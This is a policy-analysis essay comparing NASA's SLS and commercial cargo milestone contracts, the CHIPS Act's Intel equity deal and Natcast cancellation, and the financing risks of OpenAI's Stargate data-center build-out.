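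Both sides invoke a race with China. The Senate committee presented its bill as a way to keep America ahead in space. Isaacman used the same rivalry to attack how NASA had been buying its rockets. In prepared remarks published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), he promised no more "programs too big to fail, too costly to succeed" and said NASA would not compromise its plans to satisfy "the lobby of suppliers".

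### Is SLS locked in?

Congress has a good argument for keeping SLS for the next few missions. No other rocket on the market can yet do what NASA needs, as Fortune noted, so canceling it now would stop crewed flights to the Moon. If a landing by 2028 is worth several billion dollars, it makes sense to keep the rocket at least until then, however badly NASA managed its development.

The case for SLS is weaker for later missions. In 2021 NASA's Office of Inspector General judged that continuing to rely on such an expensive rocket would hold back the agency's long-term exploration. Congress's condition for replacing SLS could exclude a cheaper way of doing the same job. Two smaller rockets might together carry what a mission needs, even if neither matched SLS. Isaacman described China's plan to reach the Moon with two launches per mission.

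NASA has also ordered parts for flights that may never happen. As of 2023, its engine contract covered 24 new engines, enough for six missions beginning with Artemis V. If SLS retired after Artemis V, only four of those engines would fly. The booster contract extended to Artemis IX. NASA could cancel or reduce these orders, but the suppliers have a strong incentive to resist, as Clinch River's contractors did.

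The lock-in, if there is any, is therefore political and mostly concerns the missions after 2028. The 2025 law adds to it by providing money several years ahead, so SLS depends less on the kind of yearly funding vote that ended the supersonic airliner.

### How the cargo program worked

NASA had fewer existing commitments when it set up COTS in 2006. The Shuttle was due to retire, and the agency set aside about $500 million to help companies develop their own ways of supplying the space station. That August, it chose two companies through a competition. SpaceX, which was four years old and had not yet reached orbit, could earn up to $278 million, and Rocketplane Kistler could earn up to $207 million.

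NASA signed Space Act agreements, which are looser than ordinary government purchase contracts. Each company proposed a list of milestones, with a date, a test of completion and a fixed payment for each. Some milestones were technical, such as a design review, an engine test or a demonstration flight. Others were financial and required the company to show it had raised a set amount from investors.

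Each company first did the work with its own money. NASA then checked the result against the agreed test and paid the fixed sum if it passed. The company covered any cost overruns. If the result failed the test, NASA paid nothing for that milestone and could renegotiate the date or end the agreement. The companies kept their designs and could sell flights to anyone. The government now uses milestones in much the same way in its subsidies for chip plants.

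### Dropping Rocketplane Kistler

Rocketplane Kistler wanted to finish the K-1, a reusable rocket that one of its predecessors had partly built before going bankrupt in 2003. Beyond NASA's $207 million, the company needed roughly $500 million from investors. It completed its early milestones and collected $32.1 million from NASA, but in the spring of 2007 it missed a milestone for raising private finance. NASA gave formal notice that September and ended the agreement in October, about 14 months after signing it.

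NASA held another competition for the remaining $175 million or so, and in February 2008 offered up to $170 million to Orbital Sciences, an established maker of small rockets and satellites. Rocketplane Kistler filed a protest and lost.

NASA could stop paying for the K-1 without proving that the rocket would not work, because it had agreed in advance that failing to find investors was a reason to stop. The project might have been technically sound, and its owners could point to a partly built rocket, much as Clinch River's defenders pointed to finished equipment. The finance milestone also came early, before the company had built much of a constituency with public money.

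### What SpaceX and Orbital delivered

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket first flew in June 2010, and its Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012. Orbital's Antares rocket flew in April 2013, and its Cygnus spacecraft reached the station that September. Both companies finished nearly three years later than first planned. NASA had ended Rocketplane Kistler's agreement for missing dates, but it kept its agreements with SpaceX and Orbital because they were still making progress. Waiting cost the agency little because it paid only for completed work.

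| Company | Original maximum | Added later | NASA paid | First delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocketplane Kistler | $207 million | None | $32 million | None |
| SpaceX | $278 million | $118 million | $396 million | May 2012 |
| Orbital | $170 million | $118 million | $288 million | September 2013 |

In 2010 and 2011 NASA obtained more money from Congress and gave each company $118 million for extra milestones, increasing its funding for SpaceX by 42 percent and for Orbital by 69 percent. The milestones were mostly tests to reduce the risk of failure. Orbital's included a test flight of Antares before the rocket carried a spacecraft to the station. NASA got additional testing for the money, so the payments were not simply reimbursements for overruns, but a careful company might have paid for some of the tests itself.

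By the time Dragon left for the International Space Station in May 2012, NASA had already paid SpaceX about $381 million of a possible $396 million, so it could have withheld only the last $15 million if the flight had failed. SpaceX's larger incentive was a separate contract to deliver cargo regularly.

### NASA's comparison with a conventional purchase

In 2011 NASA used a computer model based on more than 130 earlier NASA and Air Force projects to estimate what it would have cost NASA to develop Falcon 9. The estimates were about $4 billion for a traditional purchase and $1.7 billion for a more commercial one. SpaceX had spent about $300 million on Falcon 9 and another $90 million on a smaller rocket it had learned from. Those two figures, which NASA checked, cover only the rockets, so they are not directly comparable to the $396 million in NASA payments, which also supported Dragon.

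Most of this tenfold difference, which admirers of commercial purchasing often cite, had little to do with the contract. When the estimators gave the model better information about how SpaceX designed and built Falcon 9, its predictions fell to about $1.4 billion for a traditional purchase and about $440 million for a commercial one. The commercial figure was close to what SpaceX had spent.

By this estimate, about $2.6 billion of the original gap came from the rocket's design and manufacture, or from the model's poor assumptions about them, and a little over $900 million came from the way NASA bought the rocket. The smaller figure includes more than the effect of milestones, because a commercial purchase also means fewer government inspectors and more freedom for the company to choose its own methods. It also relies on a model's prediction rather than the price of a rocket that NASA bought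 in the traditional way.

### How much to credit to milestones

Comparing COTS with SLS is even less fair. The first Falcon 9 could lift about 10 metric tons to low Earth orbit, while the first version of SLS can send 27 metric tons to the Moon, a much harder task. SLS also had to be safe enough to carry people, while COTS rockets carried only food and equipment. Most of the difference between the $716 million for COTS and the $23.8 billion for SLS is therefore not evidence about the effect of how NASA paid.

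Private demand explains another part of the difference between the two programs. SpaceX expected to sell Falcon 9 launches to satellite companies, and put more than $450 million of its own and its investors' money into the COTS work. In 2010 no private company had an obvious use for a rocket the size of SLS, so a firm asked to share the rocket's cost would probably have refused, or charged NASA enough to recover the whole investment.

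Orbital is a useful check on this explanation because its rocket, Antares, never attracted a significant private market and has carried cargo for NASA. Orbital still finished the work and paid its share of the costs, so the payment method could work without private customers. But Orbital did have a large government customer. In December 2008, before either rocket had flown, NASA promised SpaceX $1.6 billion for 12 cargo deliveries and Orbital $1.9 billion for eight. Those contracts made it much easier to justify investing in the rockets, whereas Rocketplane Kistler had to look for investors without such a contract.

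Milestone payments did the most to limit NASA's losses when a company failed or ran over budget. They saved about $175 million on Rocketplane Kistler and kept NASA from automatically paying for nearly three years of delay at each of the other two companies. Under a cost-plus contract, the government would have paid for much of that extra time. Falcon 9's low cost was due more to SpaceX's engineering, though a fixed payment gave the company a good reason to economize.

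NASA's later experience supports this narrower view. It used a similar approach to buy spacesuits and robotic deliveries to the Moon, for which private demand is uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service, the inspector general found that the approach was a poor fit for the amount of development the spacesuits still needed. For the lunar deliveries, NASA had relied on overly optimistic market forecasts, which led to delays and higher costs.

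The threat to stop paying a company also depends on having an alternative. When NASA dropped Rocketplane Kistler, the Shuttle and Russian spacecraft were still supplying the space station, SpaceX was developing its own cargo spacecraft, and NASA could give the money to another company. SpaceX and Blue Origin are now developing lunar landers for NASA, and both are behind schedule. NASA is considering their proposals to speed up the work because a landing by 2028 requires at least one of the companies to succeed.

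## The CHIPS Act and Intel's released milestones

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build chip plants and related facilities in the United States, and $11 billion for research. The Department of Commerce pays for the plants as companies meet milestones, much as NASA paid for its cargo spacecraft. But in August 2025 Commerce released Intel, which held about a quarter of the grant money, from all its remaining milestones and took a 9.9 percent stake in return. The same month, Commerce canceled a $7.4 billion agreement with Natcast, the nonprofit that was setting up the department's main research center.

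### Why Congress passed the act

Congress was worried mainly because a worldwide chip shortage had idled car factories and because most of the world's most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. According to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), the shortage exposed long-term risks in the supply chain. The law required Commerce to give priority to gaps in domestic supply and to chips needed for national security.

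This case did not depend on a belief in short AI timelines. Congress authorized the program at the start of 2021 and funded it in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The race argument came later, and by July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan listed chip plants among the things the country needed to win. That September, the Commerce Department listed AI first among its interests in a new call for research proposals.

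If powerful AI takes longer to arrive than expected, the newer argument for the plants will weaken, but the United States will still depend on Taiwan. The plants could not have been built in time to relieve the shortage that prompted the law, but they are insurance against another shortage, a war or a blockade. By the test for lock-in, the program therefore still had its rationale in 2025. The case matters here because it shows how firmly a government holds companies to agreed terms while it still wants what they are building.

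### Three dates and a share of the profits

Each project has its own milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. GAO describes three kinds of deadline.

| Deadline | What it covers | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated completion date | A milestone, including the final one | No penalty |
| Due date | A milestone, including the final one | The company loses the payment for that milestone |
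| Clawback date | The whole project | Commerce may demand back what it has already paid |

The gap between the first two dates allows for the delays common in large construction projects. The clawback is there because milestone payments alone would let a company collect money for the early stages of a plant and then abandon it, leaving the public with an empty building.

Commerce does not have to use the clawback, however, and demanding money from a company with a half-built plant could stop the company from ever finishing it. The threat is therefore most believable against a company rich enough to repay. Commerce can also agree to move the dates. It gave one company two more years to finish two projects so that the company could add a third elsewhere and open it sooner. That may have been a good trade, but it changed all three kinds of deadline, including the clawback dates.

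By July 2025 Commerce had also negotiated profit-sharing agreements for 27 of 40 projects. If a project earns more than an agreed threshold, the company gives the government part of the excess. According to GAO, Commerce did not expect to collect much. The agreements were meant to discourage companies from understating their likely profits to get a bigger grant, since a company that did so might later have to hand over part of the difference. Commerce has since removed the agreements for two projects and revised the agreement for another.

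A separate tax credit, now worth 35 percent of qualified investment, has no such milestones, but companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to get it. The deadline gives them a reason to break ground before they know how much demand there will be. This kind of early spending later makes finishing the project look sensible.

### The record to April 2026

By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in grants. Eleven companies other than Intel had completed and been paid for 24 milestones, about half by the anticipated date. They had met the due date for every completed milestone that had one. Another 125 milestones were in progress, nine of them past their anticipated dates.

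This record is good but has been easy to achieve so far. None of the unfinished milestones had reached its due date, so Commerce had not yet had to choose between enforcing a deadline and rescuing a late project. Many of the harder tests, such as producing chips in volume, come near the end of a project.

Intel had received its entire grant of $7.865 billion, which is 60 percent of the total paid to all companies. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion promised to them, or 22 percent. Commerce can still withhold more than three-quarters of their grants if they fail to deliver, but it has no grant money left to withhold from Intel.

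### What the amendment changed

Intel's original agreement, from November 2024, covered six projects. Intel was to invest more than $100 billion in American plants, generally avoid buying back its shares for five years, and share excess profits with the government. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion.

Commerce then removed all the milestones Intel had not yet reached, and Intel no longer has to report its progress on them. Under the new terms, Commerce would treat the projects as complete once Intel had incurred $7.865 billion in eligible costs, the same amount as the grants. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce considered all six projects complete as soon as it amended the agreement.

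Intel received about $5.7 billion earlier than planned, according to Singh and Shepardson in *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department*. It still may not use the money for dividends or share buybacks, make certain deals that would change who controls it, or expand in certain countries.

In exchange, Intel issued 274.6 million shares to the government and put another 158.7 million in escrow until the government pays Intel more money under Secure Enclave, a separate program to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Together, the 433.3 million shares were worth $8.9 billion at the agreed price of $20.47 each. The government also received an option to buy up to 240.5 million more under certain conditions.

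The new payment test rewarded a sunk cost, since Intel had already spent the money that qualified it for the final $5.7 billion. The required eligible spending was less than 8 percent of the $100 billion Intel had promised to invest, although its total spending was probably higher.

### Who wanted the deal

Court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that most of the pressure came from the government, rather than from Intel using its importance to escape its obligations. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes WIRED's reporting on the documents. In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Later that month David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said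 that refusal would have consequences he could not predict.

The board described the proposed terms in its minutes as unattractive to the company. The directors approved a deal two days later. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in April 2026, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). He claims that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10.

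If the lawyers are right, the early payment was a concession to Intel in return for the shares. Either way, Commerce had considerable power over Intel that August and used it to obtain shares rather than faster construction.

### Shares instead of conditions

The administration defended the deal mainly as a better return for taxpayers. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that the Biden administration had already committed the money and that the government "should get an equity stake" for it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker*). Trump presented the stake as a gift of about $10 billion to the American people.

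This argument is financially sound. Under the old agreement, the government would have paid Intel up to $5.7 billion more and received no shares, while under the new one it paid $5.7 billion at once and received 274.6 million shares, worth $5.6 billion at the agreed price. If Intel had missed every remaining milestone under the old agreement, the government would have kept the whole $5.7 billion, but even compared with that outcome, the new deal left it only about $0.1 billion worse off on paper. However, the government had offered the grants to get plants built, and the shares do not oblige Intel to build any.

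Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made this point in a letter to Lutnick that September. She quoted Intel's statement to investors that its obligations under the act "will be considered discharged" as far as the law allowed. Intel could now move jobs abroad and drop its planned plants. The government would have no seat on the board and, with limited exceptions, would have to vote as the board recommended. Warren did not object to public ownership as such. She had co-sponsored an amendment that would have required Commerce to take shares, share options or senior debt in return for grants. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, opposed public ownership itself and called the stake a step toward socialism.

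Warren's letter overstated some of this. The deal did have conditions, including limits on using grant money for dividends and buybacks. Intel also kept one financial reason to build, the tax credit, which did not depend on the milestones. A $20 billion plant would earn a $7 billion credit if all of it qualified. For now, the letter's weakest claim appears to be its warning that the shares were an extremely risky investment.

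| Date | Intel's closing share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (price agreed) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| June 22, 2026 (record) | $140.94 | $61 billion |
| July 15, 2026 | $102.99 | $44.6 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |

The July figures come from GAO and the others from *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). Intel's shares fell 29 percent on October 30, the day after the company gave its fourth-quarter outlook. During trading that day, they were on course for their largest fall in records going back to 1980, according to Morningstar's *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026). On December 2, they were 58 percent below their highest price of the past year, according to *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (Moadel, 2026). That would make the stake worth roughly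 $25 billion.

Even now, the paper profit is about twice the total of Intel's CHIPS grants. It doesn't show that releasing the milestones was wise, because nobody could have counted on it in August 2025. It is also weak evidence about the plants. Shares in other chip companies, including Arm and Marvell, set records in the same month as Intel's and then fell by similar amounts, so changing hopes for AI caused much of the movement in Intel's share price.

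A better argument for the amendment is that Intel was in trouble. Its share price had fallen 60 percent in 2024, it was cutting jobs, and it was struggling with a new manufacturing process. Promising a company money after it builds a plant may not help if it cannot afford to build. When Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise money, NASA gave its grant to a domestic rival. Commerce could not simply do the same, because Intel was the only American company trying to make the most advanced processors for both itself and other firms. But Commerce could have paid part of the grant early and kept some milestones for the rest. It could also have kept the progress reports, which would have cost Intel very little.

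### The Ohio plants

Intel's two plants in New Albany, Ohio, show what Commerce gave up when it released Intel from its milestones. Axios' *Intel's Ohio One project delayed until at least 2030* (2025) called the $20 billion project the largest private investment in the state's history, with a promise of 7,000 construction jobs and 3,000 permanent ones. Intel first expected to deliver chips from the site in 2025, but in February of that year it postponed the opening of the first plant to 2030 or 2031 and the second to 2032.

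That delay came six months before the amendment, so the amendment did not cause it. In *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update*, a message to Intel's Ohio staff, manufacturing chief Chandrasekaran (2025) said that builders had finished the factory's basement level the previous quarter. By that August, the Ohio project counted as complete for the purposes of the federal grant.

Work has continued since then. *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reported that Intel still called the site critical to its long-term plans but was adjusting the schedule to customer demand. Intel would not say how much it had built, and the reporter could not easily tell from outside the fence. According to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*, workers installed a large roof truss in October.

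Building slowly may be the right decision for Intel. An advanced chip plant without customers loses money heavily, and milestones can push a company to build one too early. If Intel had hurried to collect its grants, it might have ended up like the owner who has already spent 70 when the bad news arrives. The public's interest is somewhat different, because a plant that protects the country against losing Taiwan's chips has value even when it is not busy. Under the original agreement, Commerce could have considered Intel's reasons for a delay before deciding whether to extend the deadlines. Now Intel sets the pace alone, and Commerce has given up its right to regular reports on the missing milestones.

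### Does a shareholder protect its company?

Owning shares in a company might make it harder for a government to stop supporting it when it no longer deserves support. A government can be embarrassed when a company it gave a grant to fails, but if it owns shares, it also loses money, and everyone can see how much. The same worry applies to proposals for federal stakes in AI developers.

Shapiro raised the possibility of special treatment before the deal was done, telling Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple had agreed to make chips with Intel. CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple* reported that Intel's shares jumped and that Trump pointed out the government's stake was now worth $60 billion. *Trump says Apple has agreed to 'build' chips with Intel* (James, 2026)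 reported that neither company had confirmed an agreement at the time. In July Trump said on television, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months."

This is evidence that the president likes having the stake and promotes the company. It is weaker evidence that owning shares changed government policy. The government wanted Intel to succeed long before it owned any shares, and might have encouraged Apple to use Intel's factories anyway. The financial incentive is also modest. $25 billion is well under 1 percent of a year's federal spending, and Phillips notes that the government, unlike a household, doesn't need its Intel shares to pay its bills. The government lost $37 billion on paper between June and November, apparently without rescuing the company. But Intel's data-center revenue was rising quickly at the time, so a year in which Intel ran short of cash would be a better test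 of whether the stake affects policy.

The voting terms make protection more likely. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a company's strategy can vote against the directors. The government gave up most of that power, so if it wants its shares to rise, it has to use tools that only a government has, such as contracts, tariffs and pressure on potential customers. Commerce also oversees the grants of Intel's competitors, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It will have to decide whether to forgive their missed deadlines while the government owns part of Intel.

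The government's stake also discourages Intel from changing course. David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, described the arrangement as an incentive to keep control of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. Intel warned investors that the government's ownership might limit its ability to make deals that would benefit shareholders. The government may have intended this, since selling the foundry could leave the country without an American-owned maker of advanced chips. But the same terms will make the foundry harder to sell even if it keeps losing money and someone else could run it better.

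But shares have a salvage value, because the government can sell them whenever the agreement allows. A government that followed the forward-looking rule would find it easier to leave Intel now than before the deal. Selling would still be politically difficult, because a large sale would probably lower the price, and investors and Intel's customers might conclude that Washington had lost confidence in the company. Warren asked Lutnick on what terms the government could sell. Publishing a schedule of sales would reduce the risk that people interpret each one as a loss of confidence in Intel.

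Intel was the first company to give the government shares or options in return for CHIPS money, and by July 2026 seven more had done so or agreed to. One of them, USA Rare Earth, gave shares worth $277 million, the size of its grant. The Commerce Department also planned to take equity in return for nine preliminary awards in quantum computing, worth about $2 billion, and announced seven more for computing supplies that month.

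### The end of Natcast

Commerce did, however, cancel awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for research under the CHIPS Act. Of that, $7.4 billion was for Natcast, which was to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could share expensive equipment and develop new kinds of chips.

Natcast had signed up 200 members and chosen locations for its main facilities. It had promised $825 million to a New York nonprofit for research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The nonprofit had started hiring and buying equipment. In August 2025, Commerce declared its agreement with Natcast void in a letter. Natcast laid off all its staff and closed in September.

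Commerce's reason was the Government Corporation Control Act, which forbids an agency to set up a corporation to do the agency's own work unless Congress has specifically allowed it. Commerce had recruited a committee to choose Natcast's board, and the Justice Department concluded that this amounted to setting up the corporation. The Justice Department had earlier advised that the arrangement was lawful, but said it had since found errors in its reasoning.

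If the Justice Department's second opinion was right, Commerce could not continue with Natcast as before. But it could have asked Congress to authorize Natcast, or prepared another operator before closing it. Commerce did not publish a new charter for the center until April 2026, eight months later. Under the charter, Commerce will run the center itself. As of May 2026, its officials had not spoken to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. GAO put the loss at $64.1 million in closing costs, such as leases, and at least two years of planning. Commerce recovered most of the other money it had paid.

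The legal argument also applies only to Natcast. In December 2025 Commerce ended a $285 million award for an institute working on digital twins, virtual models of factories that engineers use to test changes. The institute had recruited more than 100 members. Commerce cited its right to terminate for convenience, and officials told GAO that the project did not match the administration's priorities.

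Commerce treated a company in a smaller program for chip packaging (connecting and enclosing chips) differently from Intel. The company, which had a $100 million award, received about $11.3 million for milestones it completed up to April 2025. It kept completing milestones until February 2026, but Commerce stopped paying, and the company eventually stopped work. Intel received $5.7 billion without having to complete its remaining milestones.

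These cancellations show that large federal commitments can be easy to undo, but they are less convincing as examples of good course correction. The country still needed chip research, and GAO found no detailed plan for meeting that need by other means. Commerce has accepted GAO's recommendation to write one. Direct investments in companies may produce more than a shared research center would have, but Commerce stopped the center before making that case.

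### Why Intel was paid and Natcast was dropped

Hostility to a predecessor's program cannot explain the difference, because both agreements came from the Biden administration and Trump had called the whole CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing". The amount of money cannot explain it either, since the two awards were similar in size.

Physical investment explains part of the difference between Intel and Natcast. Intel had factories, tens of thousands of employees and billions of dollars of its own money in half-finished buildings, while Natcast had leases, a staff and plans. Commerce could recover most of what it had paid Natcast because Natcast had spent so little of it. Across all the research programs, Commerce had spent only about 5 percent of the $11 billion. Being at an early stage also made Natcast easier to stop, as it did the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped before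 the first prototype was finished.

The plant program also has a much broader constituency. GAO lists projects in 23 states, which elect 46 senators, and Arizona's projects alone account for $15.84 billion in grants and loans. Natcast's supporters were also spread out, but most of its members were companies and universities for which a shared laboratory was a useful extra. Some probably hoped for their own grants from Commerce and had little reason to fight the department over Natcast's.

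The last difference may have mattered most, because the administration wanted something in return for its money and Intel, unlike a nonprofit, had shares to offer. Commerce's new research awards fit this explanation. The first three went to companies that agreed to give the government equity, and GAO could not tell from public information how the awards served the research programs Congress had ordered.

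The 23 other companies with plant grants have seen from these two cases that Commerce will give up milestones in exchange for shares, and that it sometimes stops paying recipients who meet their milestones. The first company about to miss a due date will have good reason to propose a deal like Intel's.

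## Stargate and the private data-center build-out

The CHIPS Act grants are small next to what private companies have promised to spend on data centers. The best-known of these private plans is Stargate, a $500 billion project that OpenAI announced at the White House in January 2025. The announcement included no federal money, so the backers can shrink the plan without asking Congress. They changed several parts of it in 2026, but mostly by moving or delaying capacity, and construction across the industry hardly slowed.

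### The announcement

President Trump introduced Stargate on his first full day back in office, alongside the leaders of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised $500 billion over four years, with the first $100 billion to follow "immediately". SoftBank took responsibility for financing and OpenAI for operations.

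The companies said that the project would "secure American leadership in AI" and help protect national security. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said that artificial general intelligence was coming "very, very soon", according to Just Security. President Biden had already supported such projects a week before leaving office, when he ordered agencies to lease federal land for very large AI data centers.

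That October Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, made a fuller race argument in a letter to the White House science office. He wrote that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. But China's new capacity serves its whole economy, and much of it is solar and wind, which generate power only part of the time. The United States still had most of the world's advanced AI computing clusters that year, so China's lead in electricity had not given it a lead in AI computing.

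The announcement described the partners' intention to spend $500 billion but did not bind anyone to spend it. The binding commitments are in separate contracts for each site. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, did not depend on the White House event, since workers had begun clearing land there in 2024.

### What exists now

The research group Epoch AI tracks the sites through satellite images, company statements and public filings. The figures below come from its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and companion pages on Shackelford, New Mexico, Michigan, Wisconsin and Milam, last updated between May and November 2026. Power figures cover only the computers.

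| Site | Planned power (megawatts) | Estimated cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | $31.2 billion | Running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 | $53.0 billion | First building due August 2027, last November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 | $66.3 billion | Due end of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 | $37.4 billion | Due end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 | $34.2 billion | Due end of 2028 |
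| Milam County, Texas | 857 | $32.5 billion | Due end of 2028 |
| Total | 6,721 | $254.6 billion | |

A seventh site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a factory for servers and will probably have a small data center. With cooling and other equipment included, the seven sites would draw more than 9 gigawatts, comparable to New York City's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

Abilene accounts for about an eighth of the planned power. In September Oracle confirmed that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there. Epoch estimates that the other two were running by November, based on how long an earlier building took. Such estimates can have large errors. In April Epoch halved its figure for Abilene after a post by Oracle implied that two buildings it had counted were not yet operating.

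Nearly two years after the announcement, about $31 billion of capacity was running. The companies have spent more than that, because Epoch counts a building's cost only once it operates, and the other sites already have foundations or steel frames. Even so, the six sites together would cost about half of the $500 billion. OpenAI's own figure was higher, with Lehane writing of more than $400 billion for nearly 7 gigawatts, but he gave no breakdown.

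OpenAI's plans have since grown much larger. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, reported a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a lease in August 2026 for a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which would be as large as all of Stargate as OpenAI first described it.

### What is sunk, and for how long

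Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computers and related equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar share for computing equipment, about two-thirds. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the Georgia site would cost about $130 billion with its computers, so the reported $30 billion probably excludes them.

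The computers age much faster than the building and power equipment. If the computers are worthless after five years and everything else lasts twenty, the computers in a 200-megawatt campus would lose $1.12 billion of value a year, and the rest only $0.13 billion. A company that misjudged demand would lose most of its money on computers, and quickly. But it would also have a natural point to stop after five years, because keeping the campus at the frontier would mean buying another $5.6 billion of computers.

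Oracle will rent the New Mexico campus for 18 years, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-center projects. That is long enough to wear out three sets of computers. Oracle owes the rent whether or not it keeps using the building, so future rent counts the same as a sunk cost under the forward-looking rule, although it is not strictly one because Oracle has yet to pay it. Only the part that Oracle could avoid, by subletting the campus or paying the landlord to release it, counts in favor of leaving.

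The same distinction matters for the industry's headline totals. In October 2026, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported a Bloomberg count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The count covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. It overlaps with Stargate because Oracle is in both. Some of this spending will be easier to avoid than the rest, so the total is an upper limit on what the companies are locked into paying.

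Meta kept more freedom at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, Van Nieuwerburgh's main example. It rents the campus for four years at a time, with options to extend. In return, it promised to pay the owners if it leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value. The payment is capped, so Meta knows the most that leaving could cost, whereas Britain had no such figure for Concorde. The owners bear any loss above the cap.

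### Who loses if demand falls

A subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl is responsible for building the New Mexico campus. Oracle will rent the campus and own the chips, which OpenAI will use. The site is part of an agreement between OpenAI and Oracle to invest more than $300 billion in 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*.

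If OpenAI could not pay, its shareholders would lose their investment, but OpenAI would not own the empty campus. Oracle would have to find another user for the chips while still paying rent. Blue Owl and its lenders would lose money only if Oracle also defaulted, and they could then rent or sell the building to someone else.

Oracle is therefore the most exposed company in this chain, and it has less cash than its larger rivals. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle spent $28.5 billion on equipment and construction in one quarter of 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was minus $5 billion.

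Van Nieuwerburgh puts capital spending by the same five companies at over $800 billion in 2026, more than their operating cash flow for the first time. Even these richer companies therefore rely more on outside investors. These investors will make long loans because a tenant such as Microsoft or Google is very likely to pay its rent. AI developers that rent through those companies benefit from their good credit.

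Suppliers carry some of the risk too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing computers and data centers for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. About $35 billion of it pays for systems built on Google's chips. The chip company Broadcom has promised conditional support for much of that $35 billion if Anthropic stops paying, and Google has made a similar promise for the data centers.

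A supplier's guarantee of its customer's debts is least reliable in a slump, when lenders are most likely to need it. A slump in AI would cut Broadcom's sales at the same time as it had to cover Anthropic's debts. In ordinary times, the guarantee also gives Broadcom a reason to help keep Anthropic in business, because a default would leave Broadcom with debts to cover as well as lost orders.

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Part of the opacity is deliberate. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) described companies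 structuring leases to limit the liabilities in their accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh's analysis points to the same danger, that a company can report little debt while the projects it rents from borrow heavily.

A fall in demand would therefore hurt people besides the shareholders of AI companies, and regulators might not know in advance who those people were. This does not mean that a crash is coming.

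### How the plans changed in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of total power and decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjoining 900-megawatt site. During the previous winter, problems with power and cooling equipment had shut Abilene down for days at a time, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

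OpenAI changed its mind about the site, but this did not reduce construction. Another tenant took the site and OpenAI moved its demand elsewhere, so the industry's total construction may even have risen.

The episode shows how much salvage value a site has while demand is strong. A company can leave easily while its rivals are expanding. But in a general slump, many companies would be trying to get rid of space and few would want it, so most would find no buyer at a good price.

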